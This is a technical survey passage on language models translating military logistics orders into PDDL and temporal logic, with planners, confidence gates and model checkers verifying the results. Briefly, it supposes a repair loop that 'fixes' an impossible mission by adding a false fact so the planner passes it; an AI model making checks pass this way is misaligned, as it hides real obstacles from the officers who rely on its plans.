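Liu and colleagues counted a translation as a success if the planner could solve it. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) argue that this isn't enough, because a model can write a solvable file that is unrelated to the request. They wrote a program that turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, fills in anything the goal implies, and tests whether the result matches the correct graph.

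On their benchmark, 96.1% of GPT-4o's files parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Anyone who accepted every solvable file would have accepted nearly three wrong ones for each right one.

Those numbers probably exaggerate how badly GPT-4o misread the problems. Many errors came from models attaching types to objects in domains that don't use types, apparently because they had seen other versions of the puzzles in training. Accuracy rose a lot when the researchers ignored that mistake. Descriptions that summarised a situation, such as "turn each stack upside down", were also much harder to translate than ones that listed every fact, such as which block should end up on which. A commander's order is closer to the summary, because it would not normally spell out facts like "the light truck is at the depot and the light truck is empty".

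Newer models make far fewer errors on simple puzzles. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models* (2026), Saraiva and Kirste had two open models translate 2,550 problems from Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers (a puzzle about planetary exploration). When the models wrote each file in one go, Qwen 3.5 got 7.06% of the files wrong and GPT-OSS 5.53%. Saraiva and Kirste also cite a study in which Gemini 3 Flash translated all 200 Blocksworld problems correctly.

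Their main proposal was to have the model build the specification through a series of calls to a planning library instead of writing the file in one go. The library keeps the official copy and checks each addition against the domain file. In the resupply mission, the model would declare the two trucks, then the places, then the starting facts. If it gave a location for a third truck without declaring it, or wrote `(bears depot forward)` without naming a truck, the library would reject the call and return an error with the reason. The model could then fix that one line instead of rewriting the file.

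This cut the errors to 0.24% for Qwen and 0.59% for GPT-OSS, or 21 wrong specifications in total. Seven of the 21 still led to valid plans by luck. The error rate didn't rise noticeably with problem size, unlike when the models wrote whole files. The library rejected 1,612 of about 93,000 calls, which suggests that its checks accounted for much of the improvement. Before solving, the system asked the model to review its specification, but this turned a wrong specification into a right one in only 2.7% of runs.

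About 82% of the remaining wrong specifications contained a false extra fact about the starting situation, while 41% lacked a true one (some had both). The false extra facts are worrying because the library can accept them. For example, it would accept a line that lets the heavy truck cross the bridge, because the line uses a real condition, a real road and a real truck.

Saraiva and Kirste's problem descriptions were also easy to read because software generated them from templates. The researchers note that their method still needs testing on real users' language, with its ambiguities and gaps.

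### One extra sentence

Real requests usually come with conditions attached, and models handle these much less well. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added one sentence to each of 200 puzzles about stacking blocks or searching a house. One sentence required the yellow block to move immediately after every move of the red block. Others changed the start or the goal, or forbade certain situations. These additions often halved performance. The performance of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model tested, fell by about 30%.

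Models that planned directly did better overall than models that translated for a solver, with or without the extra sentence. Translation held up better on problems with 50 blocks, but adding the sentence removed that advantage. PDDL3, a later version of the language with a special section for constraints, did no better than ordinary PDDL because the models made more syntax errors in it.

The models in this study had to write the domain file as well as the problem file, which is harder than the task in LLM+P. But even when an expert has already written a good domain file, a single sentence in an order can force a change to it, and military orders contain many such sentences. Suppose the resupply order adds that the two trucks must never be at the forward unit together, in case of shelling. The problem file cannot express this, so someone has to add a new condition, such as `occupied`, to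 both the preconditions and the effects of driving.

### What planner feedback can fix

The planner reports an error when it cannot read or solve a file, so a retry loop can send that error back to the model. Jiang and colleagues did this for up to five rounds. In their example, a model declares the package, truck, starting point and destination correctly but omits the road between two places. The planner finds no plan, the feedback identifies the missing connection, and the model adds it.

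Most of their improvement, however, came from training the models beforehand. Training raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's readable files that the planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.1%, and the retry loop brought it to 80.7%. Feedback helped more in *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation* (Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang, 2025), where it roughly doubled Qwen-3 32B's share of correct results on Blocksworld and raised it by up to half on Logistics.

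In the same study, the researchers forced a related model, Qwen-2.5 32B, to write only text that PDDL's grammar allows. This guaranteed that its files had no syntax errors, but 98% of them were still wrong in substance.

A loop of this kind stops when the planner finds a plan, even if the file describes the wrong mission. Huang, Mohan and colleagues found that after models had revised their files in response to solver errors, the remaining errors were mainly semantic. Omitting fuel from the goal would never trigger a retry.

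The loop may also create errors. If the light truck breaks down, for example, the resupply mission becomes impossible, and the planner correctly finds no plan. A model that has learned to look for a missing fact when this happens may "repair" the file by letting the heavy truck cross. Jiang and colleagues instruct the model to make minimal edits and keep the task's meaning, which should help. But every problem in their test set had a solution, so their results don't show how often a loop would make an impossible mission look possible.

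*Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of repair with HALO, a system of 21 specialised routines, most of them prompts for a language model. One fixes syntax, another removes invented conditions, and another adds missing starting facts. A small trained model picks the next routine, and the loop continues until VAL accepts a plan or the budget runs out. Using this model instead of GPT-5-mini to pick routines cut the coordination cost from $0.18 to $0.004 per task without lowering the success rate.

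HALO's routines can rewrite both the domain file and the problem file, and VAL then checks the plan against the rewritten versions. VAL will therefore miss errors in the files if they are consistent with each other. One routine shortens the list of starting facts to speed up the search, which could be dangerous if the list includes bans on overweight trucks.

### Letting a script write the PDDL

*DUPLEX* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2026) narrows the model's job further. The model fills in a form instead of writing PDDL. The form lists the objects, their relationships at the start and the relationships required at the end, and its permitted entries come from the domain file. An ordinary script checks the form and copies the entries into a fixed PDDL template.

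For the resupply mission, the model would list two trucks, two places and two loads, then record where each thing is and which roads can carry which trucks. The script writes the syntax, so syntax errors are no longer a problem. The extraction is easy enough that Hua and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-8B. If the planner fails, a larger model, GPT-4o, reads the error message and edits the problem file until the planner succeeds.

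| Share of tasks solved | GPT-4o plans | LLM+P with GPT-4o | DUPLEX without repair | Full DUPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight competition puzzles | 11.9% | 71.9% | 83.8% | 97.5% |
| Four kinds of household task | 27.2% | 20.0% | 50.9% | 83.5% |

The household tasks are more like military ones because their descriptions leave out facts. LLM+P did worse on them than GPT-4o planning alone, since a single unstated fact can keep the planner from finding any plan. The repair step made the biggest difference on these tasks. It can infer, for example, that a running microwave must be closed.

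Templates don't prevent entries that are well-formed but false. If the model wrongly ticks the box that lets the heavy truck use the bridge, the script copies the error and the planner finds a plan. The repair step never starts, because Hua and colleagues activate it only when planning fails.

Translation also loses any requirement that the domain file can't express. If the file has no condition for weight, a model that correctly reads "12-tonne limit" in the order can't encode it, so the planner never receives the limit. A simple safeguard would be to have the model list every requirement it couldn't enter and show that list to an officer.

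A staff could take the template idea further than DUPLEX does. The script could read truck weights from the unit's vehicle records and bridge limits from the engineers' reports, compare them, and write the `bears` lines. The model would then have to supply only what is in the order, such as which loads go where. This works only as long as the records are up to date, which is often hard to ensure.

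### Who writes the domain file

LLM+P and DUPLEX both assume that an expert has already written the domain file. In an army, writing one would probably take several people. A transport officer knows what the trucks can do, an engineer knows which bridges and tracks will bear them, and a programmer has to turn their knowledge into conditions and effects. Few battalions have such a programmer, so a central school or logistics command would be more likely to write the file.

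Armies have used formal descriptions of missions before. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes CADET, a planning aid that took a structured version of the usual sketch and statement. Each unit's entry gave its side, type, size, location and strength. A typical input had 5 to 50 units and 50 to 500 boundaries, routes and other sketch features, plus the activities the commander wanted. CADET turned this into a timetable of tasks and flagged units that would run short of ammunition. A language model could take over the work of typing in several hundred entries under time pressure.

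A model can also help write the domain file itself. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 draft PDDL for 41 actions in three domains. VAL's checking tools caught syntax errors, and human experts caught factual ones, such as a missing effect. The experts didn't have to read PDDL, because GPT-4 translated each action into plain English and then put their corrections back into the file. With the corrected files, a planner could solve 48 difficult tasks. This approach is attractive for a staff because experts correct the rules once instead of inspecting every plan.

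Correcting them once can still take a long time. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2025), in *Planning in the Dark*, point out that an expert in Guan and colleagues' study needed 59 rounds of fixes for a single domain. They also worry about relying on one expert, whose reading of an ambiguous description may differ from the user's. Their example is a request to shelve books, which could mean putting them in any free space or sorting them by category. Their system generates many versions of each action and ranks the results so that the user can choose between readings.

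The sensible approach for an army is to write the domain file carefully, have several specialists test it over months, and then reuse it. This makes the bridge failure from earlier much less likely, because a group of engineers and drivers is unlikely to forget about weight. But it moves the risk to the problem file, which a model writes anew for every mission while the staff is in a hurry. A vetted drive action requires that the road can bear the truck, but somebody still has to state correctly whether this road can do so today. If shelling damaged the bridge last night and the problem file still lists it as safe for the light truck, the planner will send the light truck over it.

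Reusing a domain file also has limits. A file that experts tested in summer may have no condition for ice, and an order may add an unforeseen rule, such as the ban on having both trucks at the forward unit. An officer must then either edit the vetted file, losing some of the benefit of the vetting, or enforce the rule by hand.

### From the plan back to an order

The companies that carry out a plan receive written orders, not lists of PDDL actions. In LLM+P, the language model puts the plan into prose, and nothing checks that the prose matches the plan. HALO has the same gap because it puts the plan into words only after VAL has accepted it. Saraiva and Kirste's validity scores don't cover this step either, because they measure the planner's plan and not the model's reply to the user.

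Suppose the planner returns the correct seven-action plan for the resupply mission, and the model summarises it as "the trucks will deliver ammunition and fuel to the forward unit". This wrongly implies that the heavy truck will be used. "The light truck will deliver ammunition and fuel" is closer, but it omits the fact that there are two trips. A sergeant may then try to put both loads on at once, which would put the truck over its limit if the second load weighed more than a tonne.

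Current models may rarely make mistakes like these, since rewording seven lines is easy. The mistakes still matter because they come after the last check, and the people who act on the order never see the solved plan. They are fairly easy to prevent. A script could write the movement instructions from a fixed template, as DUPLEX does in the other direction, so that the model writes only the parts that don't affect the plan. Or a second program could extract the actions from the finished order and compare them with the planner's list.

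Some of the prose has no counterpart in the plan. An order needs times, but the basic form of PDDL used here gives only a sequence of actions. If the order states that the light truck leaves at 04:00 and is back for its second load by 06:00, the model has made up both times, unless somebody has given the planner distances and speeds to calculate them from.

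## Confirming the goal before solving: an airlift planning agent

If a language model writes the wrong destination into a problem file, the planner returns a good plan for the wrong airport. Optimisers, which search for the cheapest or fastest plan, have the same weakness. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) tested five models trained to write optimisation problems on 561 tasks each. The solver reported an optimal solution for 458 of the programs they wrote, but 166 of those solutions (36.2%) didn't match the verified answer.

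*Foundation Models for Logistics* (Yunhao Yang and five co-authors, July 2025, later revised) describes an airlift planning agent that tries to catch misread requests before it starts planning.

### From a request to a flight plan

Suppose an officer types "get the twelve medical pallets from airport 1 to airport 5 before the storm" and attaches a weather map. The agent handles the request in four stages:

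1. Perception: the agent takes in the text and the image and extracts facts, such as which airports lie in the storm's path.
2. Translation: a language model writes the goal in PDDL, here that the twelve pallets are at airport 5.
3. Planning: a planner searches for flights that achieve the goal.
4. Verification: a symbolic checker tests the flights against constraints such as cargo limits and closed routes.

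Neither the planner nor the verifier would detect a misread goal, so Yang and his co-authors add a gate between perception and planning. A language model sorts each request into one of three types: a query (look something up in the logistics database), an update (change the database) or a plan (solve a transport problem). The gate then estimates the chance that this interpretation is right. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent asks the user questions until the estimate is high enough.

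Confusing message types can lead to faulty plans. If an officer reports that a route has closed but the agent treats the message as a query, the database will still list the route as open, and the next plan may use it.

### How a distance becomes a probability

A small neural network converts each request, together with the type the language model assigned to it, into a list of numbers that serve as the coordinates of a point. Training on 400 hand-labelled requests moves points of the same type together and points of different types apart, so queries, updates and plans form three clusters. A new request near the centre of a cluster probably belongs to that type.

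A second set of 200 labelled requests, the calibration set, converts distance into a probability. If d is the distance from the new request to the nearest cluster's centre, then

estimated chance = 1 − (A × B) / C

where A is the share of other-type examples that lie within distance d of the centre, B is the share of all examples that belong to another type, and C is the share of all examples that lie within distance d.

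The estimate uses a circle around the cluster's centre that passes through the new request. It is the fraction of calibration examples inside the circle that belong to the cluster's type.

Suppose that 70 of the 200 calibration examples are plans and 130 are not, and the medical request lands near the centre of the plan cluster. Its circle contains 50 examples, 49 plans and one update. So A is 1/130, B is 130/200 and C is 50/200, and the estimate is 1 − 0.005/0.25 = 0.98. With a threshold of 0.7, the agent accepts the request and starts planning.

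One of the paper's examples would fall below that threshold. A user reports a blocking condition on the route between airports 1 and 5 that "needs to be shown", and the score is 0.607. A circle with 84 examples, 51 of them updates, would produce that number. The low score makes sense because the user may want to see the blocked route or have the database record it. A good question would be "Should I display the blocked route, or mark it as closed?"

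The system can also rewrite requests to raise their scores. It turned this one into an instruction to mark the route unavailable wherever the origin is airport 1 and the destination is airport 5, and the score rose to 0.722. The new wording is clearer, but it settles a question that only the user could answer. It also closes the route in only one direction, although the user wrote "between". The score can't detect this difference because closing one direction and closing both count as updates.

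### What the experiment measured

The researchers refined GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in two ways, using 100 examples for each. The first was training it to prefer the higher-scoring readings among several it produced for a request. The second was rewriting prompts. They then tested the agent on 200 new requests. For comparison, they asked six models, including the much larger GPT-5, to name the type of each request with no clarifying questions or further training.

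The refined agent beat all six. The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the agent | Correct type |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini without training | 73% |
| Fine-tuned, with the model's own confidence and no map | 75% |
| Fine-tuned, with an untrained map | 81% |
| Fine-tuned, with the trained map but the model's own confidence as the score | 92% |
| Fine-tuned, with the trained map and the distance formula | 96% |

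Most of the gain came from combining fine-tuning with the trained map. The distance formula added four percentage points over the model's own confidence. That is eight requests if the figures cover all 200, so the difference could be chance. The comparison with GPT-5 is also uneven, because only the small model was trained on examples of how these researchers label requests.

Across the range of thresholds, the refined agent was more accurate than the untrained models when they asked questions at the same rate. But this accuracy covers only the requests that pass the threshold, so a stricter threshold improves the score partly by excluding hard requests. The test counted questions but did not measure whether users' answers led the agent to interpret the request correctly. It also did not measure the quality of any flight plan.

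### Is the estimate a guarantee?

*Foundation Models for Logistics* calls its estimate a "probabilistic guarantee" and defines it as a lower bound on the chance that the reading is correct. The formula doesn't give such a bound, because it averages over the whole circle, while the new request is on the edge, where mistakes are usually more common.

Suppose a circle contains 70 examples, of which 60 are plans. The estimate is 86%, and the agent accepts. But if only three of the ten examples nearest the edge are plans, the chance that this request is a plan is closer to 30%.

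*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to judge whether robot plans obey rules written in English, and its worked example has the same feature. The plan lies 1.10 from one cluster's centre and 1.25 from the other's, nearly halfway between them, yet the formula, which never uses the second distance, gives 97.1%. A model checker confirmed that the verdict was correct in that case.

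Other methods have a proven error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) uses one, called conformal prediction, to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. For each calibration example, the method scores how badly the correct answer fits the model's output. It then sets a cutoff so that a chosen share of correct answers, say 90%, would score at or below it. With 200 examples, the cutoff is the 181st-lowest score, slightly above the 90% mark to allow for the small sample. Given a new instruction, the robot keeps every option that scores at or below the cutoff, then acts if one is left and asks if there are several.

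Even this proof assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and that assumption can fail without the user noticing. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions and models the same and varied only the numerical precision and the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. On a hard multiple-choice exam with a 90% target, the set contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used in calibration and 63.9% of the time, on average, when they didn't. The drop was smaller for some other combinations of model and test. A unit would be making this kind of change if it calibrated an agent on a server and then ran a compressed version on a laptop.

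Changes in the world can do more damage. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Lee calibrated predictors for eight tasks on supply chain data from February to July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested them on later data. The share of cases in which the prediction set contained the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard tests for changes in the data flagged all eight tasks, so they didn't show which predictors had stopped working.

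Neither study tested the airlift agent, and some changes may do little harm. Yang and colleagues trained their checker on simulated driving, and it still judged more than 90% of cases correctly on a walking robot and a drone. They expect it to need retraining for fields further from robotics, such as medicine. A staff that calibrates on requests from peacetime exercises can't know in advance whether the change to wartime requests will be more like the move to the drone or the change in the supply chain after July 2020. It would have to keep labelling a sample of real requests and recalibrating when few people are free to do it.

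### Destinations, deadlines and priorities

Even a perfect estimate would confirm only the type of request. "Pallets to airport 5 by 18:00" and "pallets to airport 4 by 22:00" are both plans, so they belong in the same cluster and could both score 0.98. If the model confuses one with the other, the gate will not catch the error.

This also limits the agent's questions. One of the paper's sample questions is whether the user wants to minimise cost or time. That is a good question, but a request to minimise either one is a plan, so a high score is no evidence that the user has made the preference clear. The abstract of the 2025 version described a method closer to what a staff needs, which measures uncertainty for individual fields of the specification, such as the destination.

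Errors about what the user wants remain common in newer models. *OR-License* (2026) tested eleven models on optimisation projects that start from business requirements. Mistakes about objectives and preferences, and about what is uncertain and when information becomes available, made up 69.0% of Grok 4.6's errors and 70.5% of Muse Spark 1.3's. These are shares of errors, not failure rates, but they suggest that better programming alone wouldn't fix these models' plans.

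Results are better when the request is short and an expert has already written the domain file. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on translating whole goals, mostly written by people who had never used PDDL. Half of the 90 goals could not be expressed with the files provided, and the models had instructions to explain the problem in those cases. The models got between 92% and 96% of the goals right. Each still wrote a goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible requests, which would have led a planner to solve the wrong problem. An earlier prompt without examples of inexpressible goals led to many more of these errors.

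A plain instruction to object can catch some misreadings and, unlike the airlift gate, covers the whole goal. But the goals came from planning puzzles and video games, and an airlift order is likely to be longer and leave more unstated.

### When to ask, and whom

Asking the user is often the wrong way to get missing information. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, analysed 19,022 steps from simulated customer-service tasks in retail and air travel. In 89.1% of them the missing information was a fact about the world, such as a ticket number in a database, and in 10.9% it was something only the user knew. The proportions may differ in military planning, but the same distinction applies. The agent can ask an officer whether the medical pallets matter more than the fuel, but it should get the runway's status from the airfield's records.

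Li and colleagues distinguish ambiguous requests from missing facts by having a model write several readings of the request and predict the next action under each. If the readings lead to different actions, the system asks the user. If they agree but the next action is still unclear, it looks for facts. For example, if "the northern airfield" could mean airport 4 or airport 7, the flights differ and the officer has to choose. If every reading points to airport 4 but nobody has recorded whether its runway is open, the system should check.

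Unlike the airlift gate, this test can detect a doubtful destination, because a different destination changes the action. It fails when every reading contains the same mistake. The full system, which ran on a small model, also completed only 28% of its tasks, although that was better than earlier methods.

Having the model rate how complete the request seems takes less compute. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested this on shopping and household tasks after removing details from half of them. Models found more of the incomplete requests when they rated the request separately from their confidence in the next action. But the best threshold varied by model. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 caught 62% of the incomplete requests at a threshold of 0.25 and 4% at 0.75, while DeepSeek-v3.2-exp did best at 0.75. GPT-5.1 was also overconfident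 about its actions on every benchmark.

The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake as well. If a question costs q minutes and always clears up the doubt, and a misreading costs m minutes, then asking is worthwhile when the estimated chance of a correct reading is below

1 − q/m

Suppose asking a question takes one minute. If a mistaken lookup wastes two minutes, the agent should ask only when its confidence that it understood the request is below 0.5. Wrongly closing a route might waste 50 minutes of the flight planners' time, so there the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 0.98. The airlift agent uses the same threshold for every request, so it will ask too often about lookups or too rarely about changes to the database.

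For destinations and deadlines, a staff could skip the estimate. Before each planning run, a script could print the goal in a fixed form, such as "12 medical pallets, airport 5, by 18:00, fastest route", and wait for the officer to confirm it. This check takes a few seconds and needs no calibration. The main risk is that an officer who has confirmed forty correct goals in a row will stop reading them.

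## Checking a written plan against formal rules with a model checker

The airlift agent confirms what an officer wants before any plan exists. Staffs also need to know whether a plan already written in English follows the rules in the order. Many of those rules specify which events must happen before others, and a program called a model checker can test them. It takes a rule and a description of everything that could happen under the plan, then searches for a sequence of events that breaks the rule.

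### One rule and one plan

In an invented order, one rule reads "no convoy crosses until the route is reported clear". The staff's plan reads "Engineers search the route and report when it is clear. The convoy loads, drives to the bridge and crosses." This plan follows the rule if the engineers report the route clear before the convoy crosses.

A model checker needs the plan as a set of states and the possible moves between them, which logicians call a Kripke structure. A state here records whether the engineers have reported and where the convoy is. This is the core of the plan in the notation of NuSMV, one such program:

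```
next(route) := case
    route = searching  : {searching, clear};
    TRUE               : route;
  esac;
next(convoy) := case
    convoy = loading   : {loading, at_bridge};
    convoy = at_bridge : {at_bridge, crossing};
    TRUE               : convoy;
  esac;
```

Two values in braces mean that either could come next. A convoy at the bridge may stay there or start to cross.

The rule goes into linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

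| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| F p | p is true at some step |
| G p | p is true at every step |
| p U q | q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that |
| p W q | The same, but q may never become true, in which case p stays true throughout |

The order's rule becomes ¬crossing W clear, where ¬ means "not". English uses "until" for both U and W, but with U the checker would reject even a plan that cancels the crossing when the engineers find mines, because the route never becomes clear.

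The search finds a way to break the rule in three steps:

| Step | Engineers | Convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searching | Loading |
| 2 | Searching | At the bridge |
| 3 | Searching | Crossing |

This sequence is a counterexample. It is more useful than a bare rejection because it shows the cause: the convoy can reach the bridge before the engineers finish, and nothing tells it to wait. The staff adds "halt at the bridge until the engineers report it clear", which changes one line of the file:

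```
    convoy = at_bridge & route = clear : {at_bridge, crossing};
```

Now no sequence breaks the rule. But if the staff also requires F crossing, the repaired plan fails because the engineers may never report and the convoy could wait indefinitely. The plan needs a time limit and an alternative route.

An officer could have spotted this flaw without the checker. The search becomes more useful as plans grow, because the number of combinations multiplies. This plan has six combinations, while a plan with ten units, each with three possible states, has 59,049. Eventually there are too many combinations for the checkers to search. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found that existing systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions.

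### How often the translation goes wrong

Few officers can write NuSMV files. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tested whether language models can do it for them. The researchers, who work at JP Morgan, used a simplified version of PlanBench, a benchmark of planning puzzles. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each read a plan in English, along with the starting situation, the goal and the allowed actions, and saw one worked example. They then wrote the file in four steps:

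1. Each fact becomes a true-or-false variable.
2. The starting situation sets the variables' first values.
3. Each action becomes an update that takes effect only if its conditions hold.
4. A counter makes the actions happen in the plan's order.

The rule was F goal, meaning that the plan eventually reaches its goal. NuSMV then looked for counterexamples up to a fixed length k. It does this by building one long formula,

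Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬Rule(s₀, …, sₖ)

which is true only for a sequence of states that starts correctly, makes only permitted moves and breaks the rule. A solver searches for such a sequence.

For comparison, each model also judged the plans directly. The error rates below are calculated from the study's precision, recall and accuracy, and exclude plans that got no verdict because the file was unreadable.

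| Method | No verdict | Bad plans passed | Good plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o translates, NuSMV checks | 34.6% | 40% | 54% |
| GPT-5 translates, NuSMV checks | 6.9% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o judges alone | 0% | 3% | 32% |
| GPT-5 judges alone | 0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

With GPT-5 translating, 1,000 plans would produce about 69 unreadable files, 35 good plans rejected and 3 bad plans passed. A staff could tolerate this because most of the wrong verdicts reject good plans, which then only need a second look, whereas passing a bad plan may lead to the loss of a convoy. With GPT-4o translating, the verdicts were nearly useless.

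On these puzzles, GPT-5 made fewer errors without the model checker and took about a third of the time. The checker would still give a staff a file that others can inspect and a specific counterexample when a plan fails. But those benefits are small if a model rewrites the whole file for every plan and nobody reads it.

Ramani and colleagues counted unreadable files but didn't sort the wrong verdicts by cause, and they left a list of common errors to future work. They noticed that some of GPT-5's files passed the check without fully reflecting the plan. Such errors may not lower the scores, because a file that misdescribes a plan may still lead to the right verdict.

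The encoding also seems to miss some invalid actions, because an action whose conditions fail changes nothing and the plan continues. A plan that needlessly sends an empty truck over an unsafe bridge could therefore reach its goal and pass. Catching such plans would require a separate rule for each prohibition, such as G ¬(truck on unsafe bridge).

Newer models still make mistakes when translating single rules. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly translated 97% of commands for a mine rover and 91% of instructions for an errand-running robot, but only 74% of sentences with more deeply nested conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored within three percentage points of Claude on each.

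### Sending the counterexample back

A language model that drafted a bad plan can use the counterexample to repair it, in a retry loop like LLM-Modulo's. *Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2023), which has a co-author from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, describes an early version of this idea. It applied the loop to block-stacking puzzles and checked the plans with Z3, a general-purpose solver, instead of a model checker.

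In their example, GPT-4 wrote a twelve-step plan whose fifth step was to pick up block 2 from the table, although that block was on top of another. Z3 identified the first five steps as impossible, and the system told GPT-4 that any plan starting with them was wrong. GPT-4's next plan was correct.

GPT-4 also translated the puzzle's rules for Z3, and one of the translations that Jha and colleagues print contains a serious error. Under the English rule, when a block is put down, all other blocks stay as they were. The formula instead requires every block to be different from the one being put down and to stay as it was. This is impossible, so a solver using the formula would reject every plan in which a block is put down. The researchers presumably used a corrected version, since Z3 did accept plans. In a retry loop, such an error would make the drafting model revise plans that were already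 correct.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), which concerns medical devices, found that concrete counterexamples were the strongest signal for repairing answers to questions about the requirements.

### Rules from a second model

If one model writes both the plan and the rules, it can misread the order the same way in both, and the plan will still pass the check. Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, separated the two jobs in a system for farm robots. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 turned a farmer's request into a mission plan, and another wrote the LTL rule from the same request without seeing the plan. The copies shared only the number of tasks each had found, because the researchers noticed that the copies influenced each other when they shared more.

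Another program generated example sequences that the rule would allow, and GPT-5, from a different company, judged whether they matched the request. SPIN, a model checker, tested the plan against the rule only after this check. The system treated the rule as wrong if GPT-5 rejected the examples, and the plan as wrong if SPIN found a violation. Either conclusion could be mistaken, but the researchers found that without a fixed order for deciding which was at fault, the models could keep changing their answers.

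The system ran 14 missions five times each, and 63 of the 70 runs ended with a verified plan that did what the user wanted. The checks raised 16 conflicts, and the system resolved 10 of them. In one, the request was to take two carbon dioxide readings "of two trees next to each other", which could mean one reading per tree, two per tree, or two between them. GPT-5 rejected the first rule, and the second copy of Claude rewrote it. The experiment included no runs without the checks, so it doesn't show how many missions they saved.

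One of the successful missions shows the limits of the approach. A farmer asked the robot to plant a 300-foot row of beans in a field measuring about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, yet the mission passed all five times without a conflict. The plan matched the rule and the rule matched the request, but the robot would have driven out of the field. A standing rule, "not outside the field until the mission ends", would have caught the error. A military staff also needs rules that apply to every plan, whether or not the order repeats them.

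### Do two models misread the same orders?

Separate models help most if their errors are independent. If two models each misread 5% of orders and their errors are independent, both misread the same order 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). But suppose all misreadings come from the 10% of orders that are ambiguous, and each model picks the wrong meaning half the time. Each still misreads 5% of orders, but both misread 2.5% (0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5), ten times as many. If an ambiguous order has only two plausible meanings, two models that both misread it make the same mistake, and the faulty plan passes.

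The evidence suggests that different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

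In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested something closer to rule-writing. They had AI coding agents write 48 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, all from one specification, and ran them on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Campos (2026) found the same pattern across twelve models, although mixing models helped somewhat.

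Still, when Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three versions, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million cases. The planner and rule-writer in the farm system were copies of one model, so a staff could probably reduce errors somewhat by using models from different companies, though no choice of models will resolve an ambiguous order.

Disagreements between formal translations of an order can show a staff where it is ambiguous. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) used a model to translate Texas statutes into logic, back into English and into logic again, then checked whether the two formal versions were equivalent. A model that misreads a statute the same way twice would still pass this check. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) compared rules from several translators by computing sequences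 of events that one rule allows and another forbids.

This would work well with the convoy order. One model might write ¬crossing W clear, and another G (crossing → clear), meaning that the route must be clear whenever a convoy is crossing. The two rules give different results if the engineers report the route clear at 19:00, withdraw the report at 20:00 after finding a mine, and the convoy crosses at 21:00. The first rule allows this crossing because the route had already been reported clear. An officer can use this example to say which rule is right without reading the formulas.

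### Enforcing rules during execution

A plan that passes every check can still go wrong if whoever carries it out departs from it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks for rule violations both before and during execution. It is for AI agents that call software tools, for example to cancel an airline booking. A model writes a plan with branches, and a program verifier checks that every call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. While the agent works, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule. The agent can then look in the verified plan for another way forward.

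One airline rule requires the agent to check that no flights have been flown before it cancels a booking, which has the same form as the convoy rule. The study reports the results of adding each part of the system on 50 airline tasks:

| Version | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 |
| Plan verified | 10 | 24 |
| Plan verified, built from tested sub-plans | 12 | 22 |
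| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 0 |

The monitor eliminated all violations. Verifying the plan barely reduced them but made a bigger difference to task success. Across 207 tasks, four models and three benchmarks, Soteria's success rate averaged 1.7 times that of the best rival system. The rate ranged from 9% to 90% depending on the model and benchmark, so an agent that breaks no rules may still complete few tasks.

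The zero applies only to the rules as He and colleagues encoded them. A model drafted the 98 rules, and people checked them clause by clause against the policy documents, which took a few hours per benchmark. While auditing the results, the researchers still found some rules encoded wrongly and others missing, and corrected them.

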